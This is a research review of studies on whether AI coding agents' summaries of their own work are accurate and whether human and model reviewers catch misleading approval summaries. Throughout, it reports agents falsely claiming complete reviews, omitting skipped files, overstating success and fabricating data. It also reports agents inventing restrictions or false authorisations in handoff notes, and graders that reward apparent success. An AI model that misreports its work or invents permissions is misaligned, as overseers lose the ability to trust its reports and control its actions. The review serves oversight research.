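Project maintainers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with strongly inconsistent descriptions, compared with 80.0% of the others. Most of this gap comes from one agent, Copilot, so it doesn't by itself show that reviewers notice bad descriptions and reject pull requests because of them. Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 inconsistent descriptions, and maintainers accepted only about eight of those 234 pull requests. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% for pull requests with inconsistent descriptions and 82% for the others.

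Many of the Copilot cases may be abandoned work. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the change isn't empty and to look for markers such as "[WIP]" (work in progress) or "I'm starting to work on it". If an agent describes its plan when it opens a pull request and then fails to write the code, the description will list changes that were never made, and no maintainer will accept an empty change however well the agent describes it.

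The remaining gap of about 20 percentage points is substantial. Gong and colleagues found that reviewers accepted pull requests with inconsistent descriptions less often, even after adjusting for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. It's unclear from the records whether reviewers noticed the inconsistencies or the changes themselves were worse, but they still accepted about 62% of these pull requests from the other four agents.

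### Similarity scores

Two other studies from 2026 used much of the same data and make agents' descriptions look better. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. They used models that turn a piece of text or code into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. For a description with embedding **d** and a change with embedding **c**, the similarity is

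sim(**d**, **c**) = (**d** · **c**) / (‖**d**‖ ‖**c**‖)

A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction. With one model, the median score was 0.938 for agents and 0.935 for people. With another, it was 0.830 for agents and 0.807 for people. Ogenrwot and Businge conclude that agents' descriptions match their changes at least as well as people's do.

This may be true on average, but it is weak evidence about misleading summaries. With the first model, even the worst match by an agent scored 0.72, so a high score isn't very informative unless we know how a description would score against an unrelated change. One missing line would barely alter the embedding of a long change. Gong and colleagues tried using an embedding model to find misaligned descriptions, but it flagged 60.0% of pull requests, and only 8.3% of its flags on the labelled sample were right. Ogenrwot and Businge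 included only merged pull requests, which would exclude most of the inconsistent ones that Gong and colleagues found.

*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (Pham and Ghaleb, 2026) reports more mixed results. Developers usually save their work as a series of commits, each with a short message, and a pull request can contain many commits. Pham and Ghaleb had a model write a new message from each code change and compared it with the original. Agents' messages scored higher than people's, with a median similarity of 0.72 compared with 0.68, but their descriptions of whole pull requests scored lower, at 0.86 compared with 0.88.

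The difference for whole pull requests is small, but it fits the idea that agents describe a single step better than they summarize several together. That is mildly encouraging for approval screens that cover one action at a time, but less so for summaries of an afternoon's work. However, Pham and Ghaleb compared each pull request's description with its commit messages, not with the code, so their comparison would miss an omission such as the login limit if the agent left it out of both.

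### Checking reports against the record

Checking each claim against the record reveals far more errors. Yang and colleagues took 435 reports that coding agents had written about their work in real sessions and compared them with the agents' earlier messages and tool calls. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went further than the record supported. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57.

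This is more than 20 times the rate that Gong and colleagues found, partly because the reports cover more. Each report contained nearly six checkable claims on average, many about results, such as whether a fix worked. An approval summary might contain one or two, mostly about an action that hasn't happened yet. Yang and colleagues also count unsupported claims as unfaithful, even if they might be true.

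An error rate per claim is easier to apply to a short summary. Yang and colleagues published the error rates of an automatic checker on 2,356 of the claims, which imply that about 480 of them, or one in five, were unfaithful. That is still an overestimate for approval summaries, because most of the errors were probably about whether the work had succeeded. In a separate set of 339 unfaithful claims that agents had admitted to after a user objected, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Only about one in nine misreported what the agent had done, which part of the program it had changed, or which version contained the change. If the same proportions held for the 435 reports, about 2% of all their claims would misreport one of these three things. This estimate combines two different samples, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more.

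The errors most relevant to approval are those where the agent did real work in the wrong place. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user's pull request was tracking. Before the push, a summary such as "Push the tested changes to your pull request" would have sounded safe, and the passing tests would have made it more convincing.

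The largest study of real use also found that agents often misreport their work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what the agent did. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of these episodes. The episodes became less frequent over time, but a growing share involved misreporting, so agents seem to be improving more slowly at describing their work than at other things.

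Tang and colleagues could count an error only if the developer noticed it and complained to the agent. Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports whether or not anyone had objected. But those reports came from a dataset of sessions that developers had chosen to publish, and nearly all the agents in it whose model Tang and colleagues could identify were running versions of Claude. Neither study counted how often otherwise true reports left out something important.

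### Silence and false claims

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, counted omissions separately. They asked agents running on 12 models to review every file in a folder and explain how they had scoped the review. The five tasks included checking a set of mathematical proofs and auditing the security of a billing service. The files fitted within each model's context window, the amount of text it can handle at once, so a full review was feasible.

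Smyth and colleagues then used the record of tool calls to see which files each agent had opened. They leniently counted a file as covered if the agent had seen a single line found only in that file, but agents still missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). The table shows what the agents reported in those runs, for all 12 models and for four of them.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Falsely claimed a full review |
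|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 9.8% | 56.1% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |
| All 12 models | 774 | 19.6% | 27.5% | 52.8% |

Counting only false claims can give the wrong idea of which agent's summaries are safer to use. Of the 12 models, Grok-4.6 made false claims least often by a wide margin, but it left the reader with a false impression in about three quarters of its incomplete reviews, mostly by not mentioning the files it had skipped. Opus 5 made false claims six times as often as Grok-4.6 but misled the reader least often overall.

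When agents claimed to have done a full review, the claim was false more than half the time. They falsely claimed to have covered every file in 409 runs and actually did so in only 366, so most of the claims were false even if all 366 of those reports included one.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of these defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that covered every file. Agents that told the reader their review was incomplete missed 76.8%.

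The decision to approve a payment can depend heavily on what the agent says it checked. Suppose an agent writes, "I checked all 40 invoices, and this is the only one we haven't paid." The payment order shows the payee and the amount, but not whether the agent opened the other 39 invoices. Even if it hadn't, a reviewer who compared the summary with the order's exact content would find nothing wrong.

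Some agents delegate parts of a task to other agents and then summarize what those agents report. Smyth and colleagues required this in a further experiment with six models. The agents covered more files, but when a review was still incomplete, the final report omitted this fact in 83–100% of cases, depending on the model.

The rates would probably be lower on everyday work. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to demand thoroughness, after finding that simpler collections of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. An agent that drafts a single email for approval doesn't have 40 files to skip, though the decision to send the email may depend on work that involved that many. The study also used only five tasks.

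### Permissions and restrictions that agents invent

Approval summaries often mention permission, as in "Ben has already approved this." An agent on a long task may get such a statement from its own notes. When the conversation becomes too long, the model summarizes the work so far, the software drops most of the earlier history, and the agent continues from the summary. Chu tested how often these handoff summaries misstate what the agent is allowed to do. In the main test, which used held-out tasks, Chu compared 2,138 summaries written by two small models with a record of the true permissions.

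Depending on the model, 1.2% to 2.4% of the summaries contained an invented restriction, such as a requirement to get approval for something that needed none, and 0.1% to 1.3% contained a false authorisation. Both ranges are probably underestimates, because two AI readers had to agree on each case and they read only summaries that a simple set of rules had flagged. When Chu and another person read some summaries from an earlier test, they found more errors than the AI readers did.

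An invented restriction is mostly a nuisance, because it makes the agent ask for an approval it doesn't need. A false authorisation is rarer but more dangerous. Chu restored the agent to the point just after it wrote the summary, replaced the false sentences with harmless filler and ran the agent again. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, but only from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48 runs. Chu hadn't planned to combine the results behind the first comparison, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

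Most of the false authorisations came from something the agent had read or left out. Of 42 cases on the held-out tasks, 21 followed a remark by someone with no power to approve the action, and 18 followed an approval that was later withdrawn. Invented restrictions often came from the agent's own guesses. In 46 of 64 cases in Chu's development tasks, the agent had speculated that an action might need approval, then stated that guess as a rule in its summary.

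Part of the trouble came from a vague instruction to the agents: "Some actions need approval." Chu replaced it with a sentence specifying that an action needs approval only if the rules or the user's request require it. On the held-out tasks, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and agents still asked for necessary approvals about as often. Developers could easily make the same change, at least where they have written down every approval an agent needs.

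A false statement about permission is hard to catch once it reaches an approval screen. The agent that asks to rename the folder may have only its notes to go by, so it would repeat "Ben approved this" from them. The command itself would be correct in every detail, so the reviewer would have to look up the withdrawn approval or ask Ben to find the mistake.

### What developers measure

AI companies have begun to test whether their models describe their own work truthfully. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards (reports on a model's test results and risks) for its Claude 5 models include a score for false claims of completion. They add that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists overstating success among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. A score for false claims of completion would not, by itself, detect an agent that skips files without mentioning it.

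Anthropic also reports a "surprising number" of cases in which Claude Opus 5 answered confidently although it was unsure. According to the card, Opus 5 makes up facts slightly more often than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, though it is more accurate overall. These findings concern facts about the world rather than the model's own actions, but an approval summary can contain both. For example, it might include the claim "This address belongs to your accountant", which a reviewer may have no quick way to check.

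Training may be part of the cause. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders who see only a convincing final report will reward agents for appearing to finish, and may penalise an agent that admits to a gap, but their experiments didn't test this. They cite OpenAI's explanation that its earlier model o3 made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three later GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

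Chu reports that OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's handoff summaries and 0.27% of another's because they contained instructions to hide failures or invent missing data. These models were still in training, so the figures may not apply to released products. OpenAI says that better grading lowered the rate in later training.

### Emails and payments

None of these studies measured summaries of emails or payments waiting for approval. The results for code give some idea of what to expect, but summaries of emails and payments could be more or less reliable. An email has only a few fields, so there is less to leave out, and the agent doesn't have to claim that anything works. But omitting a single address can make the whole summary misleading, while one omission from the summary of a long pull request may not matter.

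A study of emails would be fairly easy to start. Researchers could collect staged emails with the agents' summaries and use a program to list every recipient and attachment missing from each summary. Deciding which omissions are material would take longer.

Finding enough bad actions would be harder, and these are the cases where reviewers most need an accurate summary. If one in a hundred staged emails should be refused, a sample as large as Yang and colleagues' 435 reports would contain about four such emails. Even if all four had accurate summaries, the true rate of misleading summaries among bad emails could easily be one in three.

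## Whether people notice when a summary misleads them

A misleading summary does little harm if the reviewer senses that something is wrong and refuses. Hossain and colleagues, who designed the Cumulative Consent Ledger, tested how often reviewers do this. They asked 80 people to approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions, and varied how much the approval screen revealed.

### Four approval screens compared

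Each participant used one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. After two practice rounds, each person made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. The requests involved email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing. Six of the 12 requests were harmless, and the other six would have broken a restriction the user had set.

The simplest screen had only a short description of the action. The next added the exact arguments of the tool call. Another also quoted the user's restriction and listed the agent's previous actions in order. The last, the Ledger, contained the same facts as the full log but organized them around a statement of what the action would cause.

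| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision | Comprehension questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 57.1% |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 67.9% |
| Restriction and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 76.7% |
| Consequence statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 81.7% |

The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful requests that reviewers approve, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless requests they approve. The second rate matters because a reviewer who refused everything would have an unsafe approval rate of zero.

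Of the four screens, the short description is the closest to approving from an agent's summary, and people who saw only that approved more than half of the harmful requests. The descriptions must have contained some clues, because these people refused 45% of harmful requests and only 8% of harmless ones. But this screen tests only descriptions that leave things out, not false ones.

The study probably understates how much exact arguments help reviewers catch a problem like the blind-copy email. About two-thirds of the harmful requests were cumulative violations, which reviewers couldn't have detected from the arguments alone, whereas a hidden recipient appears in the arguments. Hossain and colleagues don't break down the results for this screen by type of violation, and the overall improvement of 11.7 percentage points is uncertain. A rough 95% interval that treats every decision as independent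 runs from about −1 to 24 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because each person made several decisions.

The consequence statement's improvement over the full log is also uncertain. Participants approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the statement. After adjusting for differences between tasks, scenarios and people, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the statement changed the unsafe approval rate by −7.9 percentage points (95% interval −19.7 to 3.8). The statement may therefore have prevented many unsafe approvals, or it may have slightly increased them. The evidence that it saved time is a little stronger, with an estimated saving of 5.4 seconds per decision (interval 0.1 to 11.0).

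We can be more confident that the restriction, log and exact arguments helped in combination. The unsafe approval rate was 22.5 points lower with all three than with the short description alone, which is unlikely to be chance even with groups of 20.

People also made mistakes when the screen showed everything they needed. With the consequence statement, they approved 7 of 40 requests in which the problem was visible in the call itself, even though the screen quoted the restriction the call would break. When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 requests with either the log or the statement. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

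The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media communities, with none of their own money or data at stake. Hossain and colleagues didn't preregister their analysis and describe it as exploratory. Perhaps most importantly for reviewers who rely on summaries, they assumed that every consequence statement shown in the study was correct.

### When one request in 100 is harmful

Half of the requests in the study were harmful, but in ordinary use the share would be much smaller. If *p* is the share of harmful requests, *U* the unsafe approval rate and *L* the legitimate approval rate, then out of *N* requests:

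harmful actions approved = *NpU*

harmless actions refused = *N*(1 − *p*)(1 − *L*)

If one request in 100 were harmful, 10,000 requests would include 100 harmful ones. At the rates in the study, reviewers with the short description would approve 55 harmful actions and refuse about 825 harmless ones. With consequence statements, they would approve about 24 harmful actions and refuse about 1,400 harmless ones.

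The consequence statements would therefore stop 31 more harmful actions but cause nearly 580 more mistaken refusals, or about 19 for each harmful action stopped. That is worthwhile if the harmful actions are leaks of client data, but not if they are misfiled documents. Reviewers would also spend more time reading. At the median time per decision, 10,000 decisions would take 45 hours with the short description and 92 hours with the statements.

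With either screen, only about one refusal in 20 would stop a harmful action. A reviewer who keeps finding that the refused actions were harmless will probably start to refuse fewer of them.

Reviewers also have a good reason to approve more when harm is rare. Suppose a request contains a clue, such as an unfamiliar recipient, that is four times as common among harmful requests as among harmless ones. The clue multiplies the odds of harm by four:

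odds with the clue = 4 × odds without it

In the study, the odds started at 1 to 1, so the clue would make the request 80% likely to be harmful. If one request in 100 is harmful, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same clue raises the probability to only about 4%. A sensible reviewer might therefore refuse the request in the study but approve it at work.

Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. It assumes that every request arouses some amount of suspicion, that harmful requests arouse more on average, and that reviewers refuse when their suspicion passes a threshold. A quantity called *d′* measures how well reviewers can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, wherever they set the threshold:

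*d′* = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The study's results give a *d′* of about 1.26 for the short description and 1.77 for the consequence statement.

Suppose reviewers raise their threshold until they refuse only 2.5% of harmless requests. They would then approve about 97% of all requests, as Claude Code users do. If *d′* stayed the same, they would approve about 76 of the 100 harmful actions with the short description and 57 with the consequence statement. Even with the consequence statement, they would approve slightly more harmful actions than the study's participants did with the worst screen.

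Even this may be too optimistic, because it assumes people read just as carefully when they rarely find a problem. In Anthropic's experiment, where each tester saw a single dangerous command, 86% approved it. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation, the loss of attention that comes with repetition, to become the main risk when violations are rare.

### Checking work the agent has finished

Several other studies asked people to check an agent's work after the agent had finished. By then a reviewer can't stop an action such as sending an email, but still has to decide whether to believe an account of what the agent did.

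*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that browses the web and logs its steps with summaries and screenshots.

In the opening study, participants supervised the agent on three tasks at once, and many of the results were wrong. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six cases, the agent had made up an estimate of the child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer.

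Another participant, who was ordering food, believed the agent when it wrote in its log that it had added three items to the cart, though the cart contained only two. The participant could have seen the mistake in the browser, but checking would have meant doubting a plain statement about a simple action.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter ways to present the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a written explanation with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and any assumptions the agent had made. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the explanation and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between displays, so differences in difficulty may explain some of this gap.

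Participants who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." But an agent can carry out a sensible plan incorrectly, so an approval summary that describes what the agent intended to do is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly.

In their last study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the most promising features into a new display and compared it with the original log. Participants judged 77.1% of answers correctly with the new display and 72.9% with the log, a difference of two decisions out of 48. When they correctly identified an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the log. With so few participants, this difference could be due to chance.

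The published averages imply that participants caught no more errors with the new display. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and the small gain in accuracy came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers. But participants who accepted a wrong answer were more confident about it with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

One possible reason is that the new display repeated the agent's mistakes. Its checklist marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. The researchers took these marks from the agent's account, so participants saw a green tick when the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. The study is therefore partly a test of misleading summaries, though we don't know how many of the accepted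 errors had a false tick beside them.

Hossain and colleagues also measured how closely people's confidence matched their results, using a score on which lower is better. The score was 0.143 with the consequence statement and 0.164 with the log. But people can get a lower score just by being right more often, so the difference doesn't show whether the statement made them less sure of their wrong decisions.

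### Looking beyond the summary

People catch more errors when they can compare the agent's account with something else. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, asked 20 regular users of AI agents to judge whether an agent had completed a task correctly. In some sessions, participants saw the original instruction, a checklist of completed steps and the finished result. In others, they could also open a graph of the agent's actions, with the inputs and outputs of each step.

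Participants noticed that the task had gone wrong in 7 of 23 sessions without the graph (30%) and 15 of 23 with it (65%). However, every task contained an error, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 100%, and the study could not measure whether the graph also made people reject good results.

The graph helped most when the error was visible in its shape. In one task, the instruction mixed up which news articles the agent should post to Slack and which it should save to a spreadsheet. Five of six participants caught this with the graph, compared with one of six without it. In another task, the agent looked up existing customer reviews but didn't use them to filter out duplicates. Nobody caught this without the graph, and only two of six did with it, because the only clue in the graph was a missing link between two steps.

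Wu and colleagues also recorded what people checked. Participants judged correctly in one of the ten sessions in which they looked only at the result, and in 17 of the 23 in which they compared different sources, such as the instruction and the result. Participants chose how much to check, so some of this difference may reflect who was more careful. But the difference fits what they said about their habits. One participant confirmed that three CVs had gone in and three entries had come out, and assumed the task had worked. They compared this to a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry."

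People can reasonably accept a bank statement without checking it, because banks rarely get the total wrong. Doing the same with an agent's summary is much riskier if the agent leaves things out or claims work it hasn't done.

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an Excel assistant that pauses after each important change, explains it and shows the formula so that people can check the work along the way. They had sixteen people use both this assistant and an agent that made all its changes at once and then wrote a summary, and compared the two.

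Participants detected 2.12 problems per session with the step-by-step agent and 1.75 with the one that summarized its work at the end, a small difference that may be due to chance. They also gave fuller explanations of what the step-by-step agent had done. But the finished spreadsheets were about equally good, meeting 53% of the requirements with the step-by-step agent and 50% with the other. Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part in an agent's decisions instead of reviewing them afterwards. Their evidence supports the claim that taking part helps people understand the work and feel in control, but not that it makes the finished work more accurate.

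### Overreliance and habituation

People had similar trouble with earlier software. According to Hossain and colleagues' review of past research, few Android users paid attention to permission screens when installing an app, and people tended to accept consent dialogs that looked like ones they had seen before. Researchers also found that explanations could make people rely on an AI system more when it was wrong, unless the explanation made the system's answer easier to check.

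Reviewers can approve an AI agent's bad action through overreliance, where they may read the whole summary and believe it, or through habituation, where they have stopped reading. These problems can call for opposite remedies. A clear, convincing summary may hold the attention of someone who would otherwise approve without reading, but it also gives a trusting reader more reason not to look further.

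For example, one participant in the spreadsheet study trusted the step-by-step agent more because it explained itself, and so "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking it. This could be a sensible way to save effort if the agent's explanations are reliable, but if they aren't, the person is checking least when checking is most needed.

Evidence on the screen can have the same effect even if the reviewer doesn't examine it properly. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study accepted a wrong answer because the display showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of." Others didn't open all the screenshots behind a claim, or believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something. The Ledger's links to evidence could be just as reassuring to a reviewer who never opens them.

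Fewer requests would probably reduce habituation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes users who stop paying close attention to what they approve, and Anthropic calls this effect of too many prompts "approval fatigue". But fewer requests wouldn't necessarily reduce overreliance, because a reviewer who sees only one a day could still read every word of a polished, false explanation and approve the action.

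Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of automation also weakens the skills people need to supervise it. An accountant who has spent two years approving an agent's payments may find it harder to spot a strange invoice than one who still prepares some payments by hand. This is plausible, but most of the studies above lasted about an hour or less per person, so they can't show whether it happens with agents.

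### Making approvers stop and think

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to design approval around what people need to judge well. According to the Polish science site Kopalnia Wiedzy, one of their proposals would require approvers to state their reasoning or assumptions before clicking "approve", though not for every small request.

Some older research supports making people form their own judgment instead of agreeing with the one they are shown. Sabouri and colleagues cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues, which found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software forced them to think before accepting it. But people preferred the easier designs, although they performed worse with them. Users who dislike such a step may switch it off.

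Whether it would work for an agent's summary depends on what the approver has to write. If the question about the email with the blind copy is "Why are you approving this?", the approver could type "My manager needs the report" without looking at the recipients. That would be a good reason to send the report, but writing it would not reveal the blind copy.

It would be more useful to ask the user "Who should receive this?" before showing the summary. If the user answered "my manager", fixed code could compare that answer with the addresses in the email. A mismatch would draw the user's attention to the detail that the summary left out. This only works for details the user can specify in advance, so it would help much less with a long file change, where the user may not know which lines should change.

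Taking more time doesn't by itself keep reviewers from approving harmful requests. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people took longer with the full log than with the consequence statement, yet they approved more of the harmful requests. They had to spend time piecing together what had happened from the log. A delay would be more useful if reviewers spent it comparing the action with what they wanted.

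The delay also has to be rare. At 20 seconds each, typing reasons for 10,000 requests would take about 56 hours, and people would soon learn to type "looks fine". Requiring a reason for only 5% of requests would reduce that to less than three hours. Fixed rules could choose those requests, for example by selecting payments to new accounts or permanent deletions. The agent shouldn't choose them, because an agent that has misunderstood an action could also misjudge its risk.

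Anthropic similarly recommends that people still check actions before high-risk changes, such as those to live systems, even when a model reviews the rest, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026).

None of these studies tested a rule that makes people state their reasons before approving an agent's action. The study of the step-by-step spreadsheet agent is related, because the agent made people stop at each important change, but this mostly improved how well they understood the work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest extending their own display with steps that force people to think, but leave this for future research.

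### The missing experiment

To find out whether people notice misleading summaries, researchers would need to give professional reviewers summaries that are deliberately wrong or incomplete, rarely enough that the reviewers don't expect them. Hossain and colleagues have proposed a test of wrong statements, and they also recommend varying how often harmful requests appear.

The studies above each have some of these features.

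| Study | What could mislead the reviewer | How often something was wrong | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | A short description that left out important facts | Half of requests | Unpaid volunteers |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, last study | The agent's own account, including false ticks | Half of answers | Technology company employees |
| Wu and colleagues | A checklist and a plausible result | Every task | Regular users of agents |
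| Anthropic | Nothing known, as the command was openly dangerous | One prompt per session | Paid professional testers |

*"Are You Sure?"*, by Li and colleagues, may address this question more directly. Hossain and colleagues cite it for the finding that people rarely notice when someone uses a compromised agent to deceive them. That finding isn't specific to false summaries on an approval screen, but it suggests that reviewers wouldn't be good at catching them.

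Anthropic's experiment could be adapted fairly easily. According to ITmedia's *「危険コマンド停止率、AIは89％、人間だと14％」 Claude Codeが「自動モード」をデフォルトにした理由*, a Japanese news report, the testers didn't know what the experiment was measuring, and the dangerous command never ran even if they approved it. Only the text on the screen changed. Researchers could keep the dangerous command the same and vary the description beside it:

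- Some testers would see the command without a description.
- Others would see an accurate description that mentions the danger.
- The rest would see a harmless-sounding description that leaves it out.

If testers refused just as often when shown the harmless-sounding description, they would probably be judging from the command. If they refused much less often, the description would be making people less safe. If the accurate description led many more people to refuse, that would support the argument that a plain sentence protects people better than a command they can't read. With 1,053 testers, about 350 would see each version, enough to estimate its refusal rate to within roughly five percentage points.

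The experiment should also test false statements and omissions separately, because people may be better at noticing one than the other. If the summary of the blind-copy email is "Send the report to your manager and no one else", a reviewer who glances at the recipients can see that it is false. If the summary is "Send the report to your manager", the reviewer has to notice that it leaves something out.

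Testing people in their own jobs would take longer. To estimate how often they catch a planted request to within five points, at the usual 95% confidence, researchers would need up to

1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 385

planted requests. If an accounts team approved 200 payments a day and one in 100 was a plant, a single team would take more than nine months of working days to see that many. Ten teams could do it in about a month. The researchers would have to make sure that no planted payment could actually go out, and they would need the employer's permission. They would also have to watch for word getting around, because a team that knows about the test will read more carefully than usual.

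## Whether model reviewers do better, and whether the agent's text should stay on screen

Companies have begun to send approval requests to a second model instead of the user, partly because a language model reviews its fiftieth request as carefully as its first. Anthropic made model review the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and announced in October that most Claude apps would follow. Michael and Roesner found that Codex's optional reviewer model covers every tool in the session, and that users can't choose which tools it covers.

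In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Claude Code's reviewer model blocked 89% of the same commands. The model blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the model allowed. Its success rate also stayed flat as sessions got longer. The difference between the model and the testers is very large, although Anthropic was testing its own product and the commands were openly dangerous.

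That reviewer model reads the command itself, so we can't tell from the experiment how well it would do with only the agent's description. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues compared the two kinds of display directly.

### Fifteen models and the same 34 actions

The test covered 15 models from nine vendors, including each vendor's newest text model and, where there was one, a cheaper model. Each model reviewed 34 proposed actions, of which 23 were harmful and 11 were harmless but looked a little unusual, such as an email to two people when the user had asked for it to go to both.

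The models always saw the user's request exactly as typed, with an instruction to approve the action only if it was what the user had asked for. The rest of the display varied:

- the agent's description alone
- a card that fixed code had built from the tool call, with the agent's explanation in a box marked untrusted
- the same card without the explanation

Each model judged every action four times on each display, for a total of 6,120 decisions. The table shows the results for the card with the explanation, for five of the models and for all 15.

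| Model | Harmful actions refused, description | Harmful actions refused, card | Harmless actions refused, card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52% | 100% | 0% |
| Grok-4.7 | 39% | 100% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 37% | 100% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30% | 100% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13% | 90% | 0% |
| All 15 models | 30% | 98% | 16% |

One of the harmful actions was the email with the blind copy. All 15 models approved it when they saw the description and refused it when they saw the card. One model first approved it because "the action matches the user's request exactly", then refused it because of "a recipient the user never requested".

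The agent's description helped when it happened to contain the problem. Models that saw only the description refused 96% of the actions that involved a look-alike web address, because the agent had repeated the address in its text, but none of the actions with an undisclosed recipient. With the card, the hardest cases were plausible substitutions, such as an account number with two digits swapped, but the models still refused 88% of those.

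### Why a better model can't close the gap

Some of the descriptions in the test were identical, including one for a harmful action and one for a harmless action. A reviewer who reads the same text in both cases has no basis for treating them differently. If *r* is the probability that the reviewer refuses after reading that text, then

P(refuse | harmful) = P(refuse | harmless) = *r*

A strict reviewer can raise *r* and a lenient one can lower it, but neither can tell the two actions apart. The measure of discrimination from signal detection theory is therefore zero:

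*d′* = z(*r*) − z(*r*) = 0

Any omission can have this effect. "Send the report to your manager" fits the email equally well with or without the blind copy.

When shown the description, Gemini 4 Argon refused 52% of the harmful actions, the best result, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite only 13%, perhaps because a more capable model can make better use of whatever clues a description contains. But when shown the card, every model refused at least 90%, so a developer would have gained more by changing the display than by switching to the best model.

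A card has the same limitation when a command's effects depend on the project's files, as Wu and colleagues showed with `make clean`.

The 98% is probably also too high for everyday requests. The test used specific instructions, so a model could compare the recipient, file or amount with what the user had typed. Anthropic tested its reviewer model on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and the reviewer let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't clearly agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Listing the command's arguments on a card wouldn't show what the user meant.

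### Refusing harmless actions

The models refused 16% of harmless actions when they judged from the card and none when they judged from the agent's description. Kodathala and colleagues attribute most of these refusals to a flaw in their test material. To avoid using real content, they had filled the bodies of messages and uploads with labels such as "report placeholder". Only the card showed these labels, so a model reading it could reasonably object that the agent was about to send a placeholder instead of the report.

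The models refused harmless actions on the card 103 times in 660 decisions, and gave the placeholder as the reason in 88 of them. Without those refusals, the rate would be

(103 − 88) / 660 ≈ 2.3%

All 15 of the remaining refusals concerned a single payment, whose memo referred to an earlier credit that the user had not mentioned. The lower figure relies on the models' stated reasons, and a model that objected to the placeholder might have objected to something else in a real message. With only 11 harmless actions, one awkward example can also change the rate a lot.

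The placeholder could have inflated the 98% too, if models refused harmful actions because of the placeholder and not the harm. This can't account for much of the improvement, because only 81 of the 1,348 refusals of harmful actions mentioned the placeholder, and counting all 81 as misses would still leave a rate of 92%.

Reviewers would probably refuse a smaller share of harmless actions in ordinary use, because the harmless actions in this test were chosen to look suspicious. Anthropic's reviewer model blocked 0.4% of the harmless calls in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's employees. But if one action in 100 is harmful, a reviewer that refuses 2% of harmless actions would still refuse about twice as many harmless actions as harmful ones.

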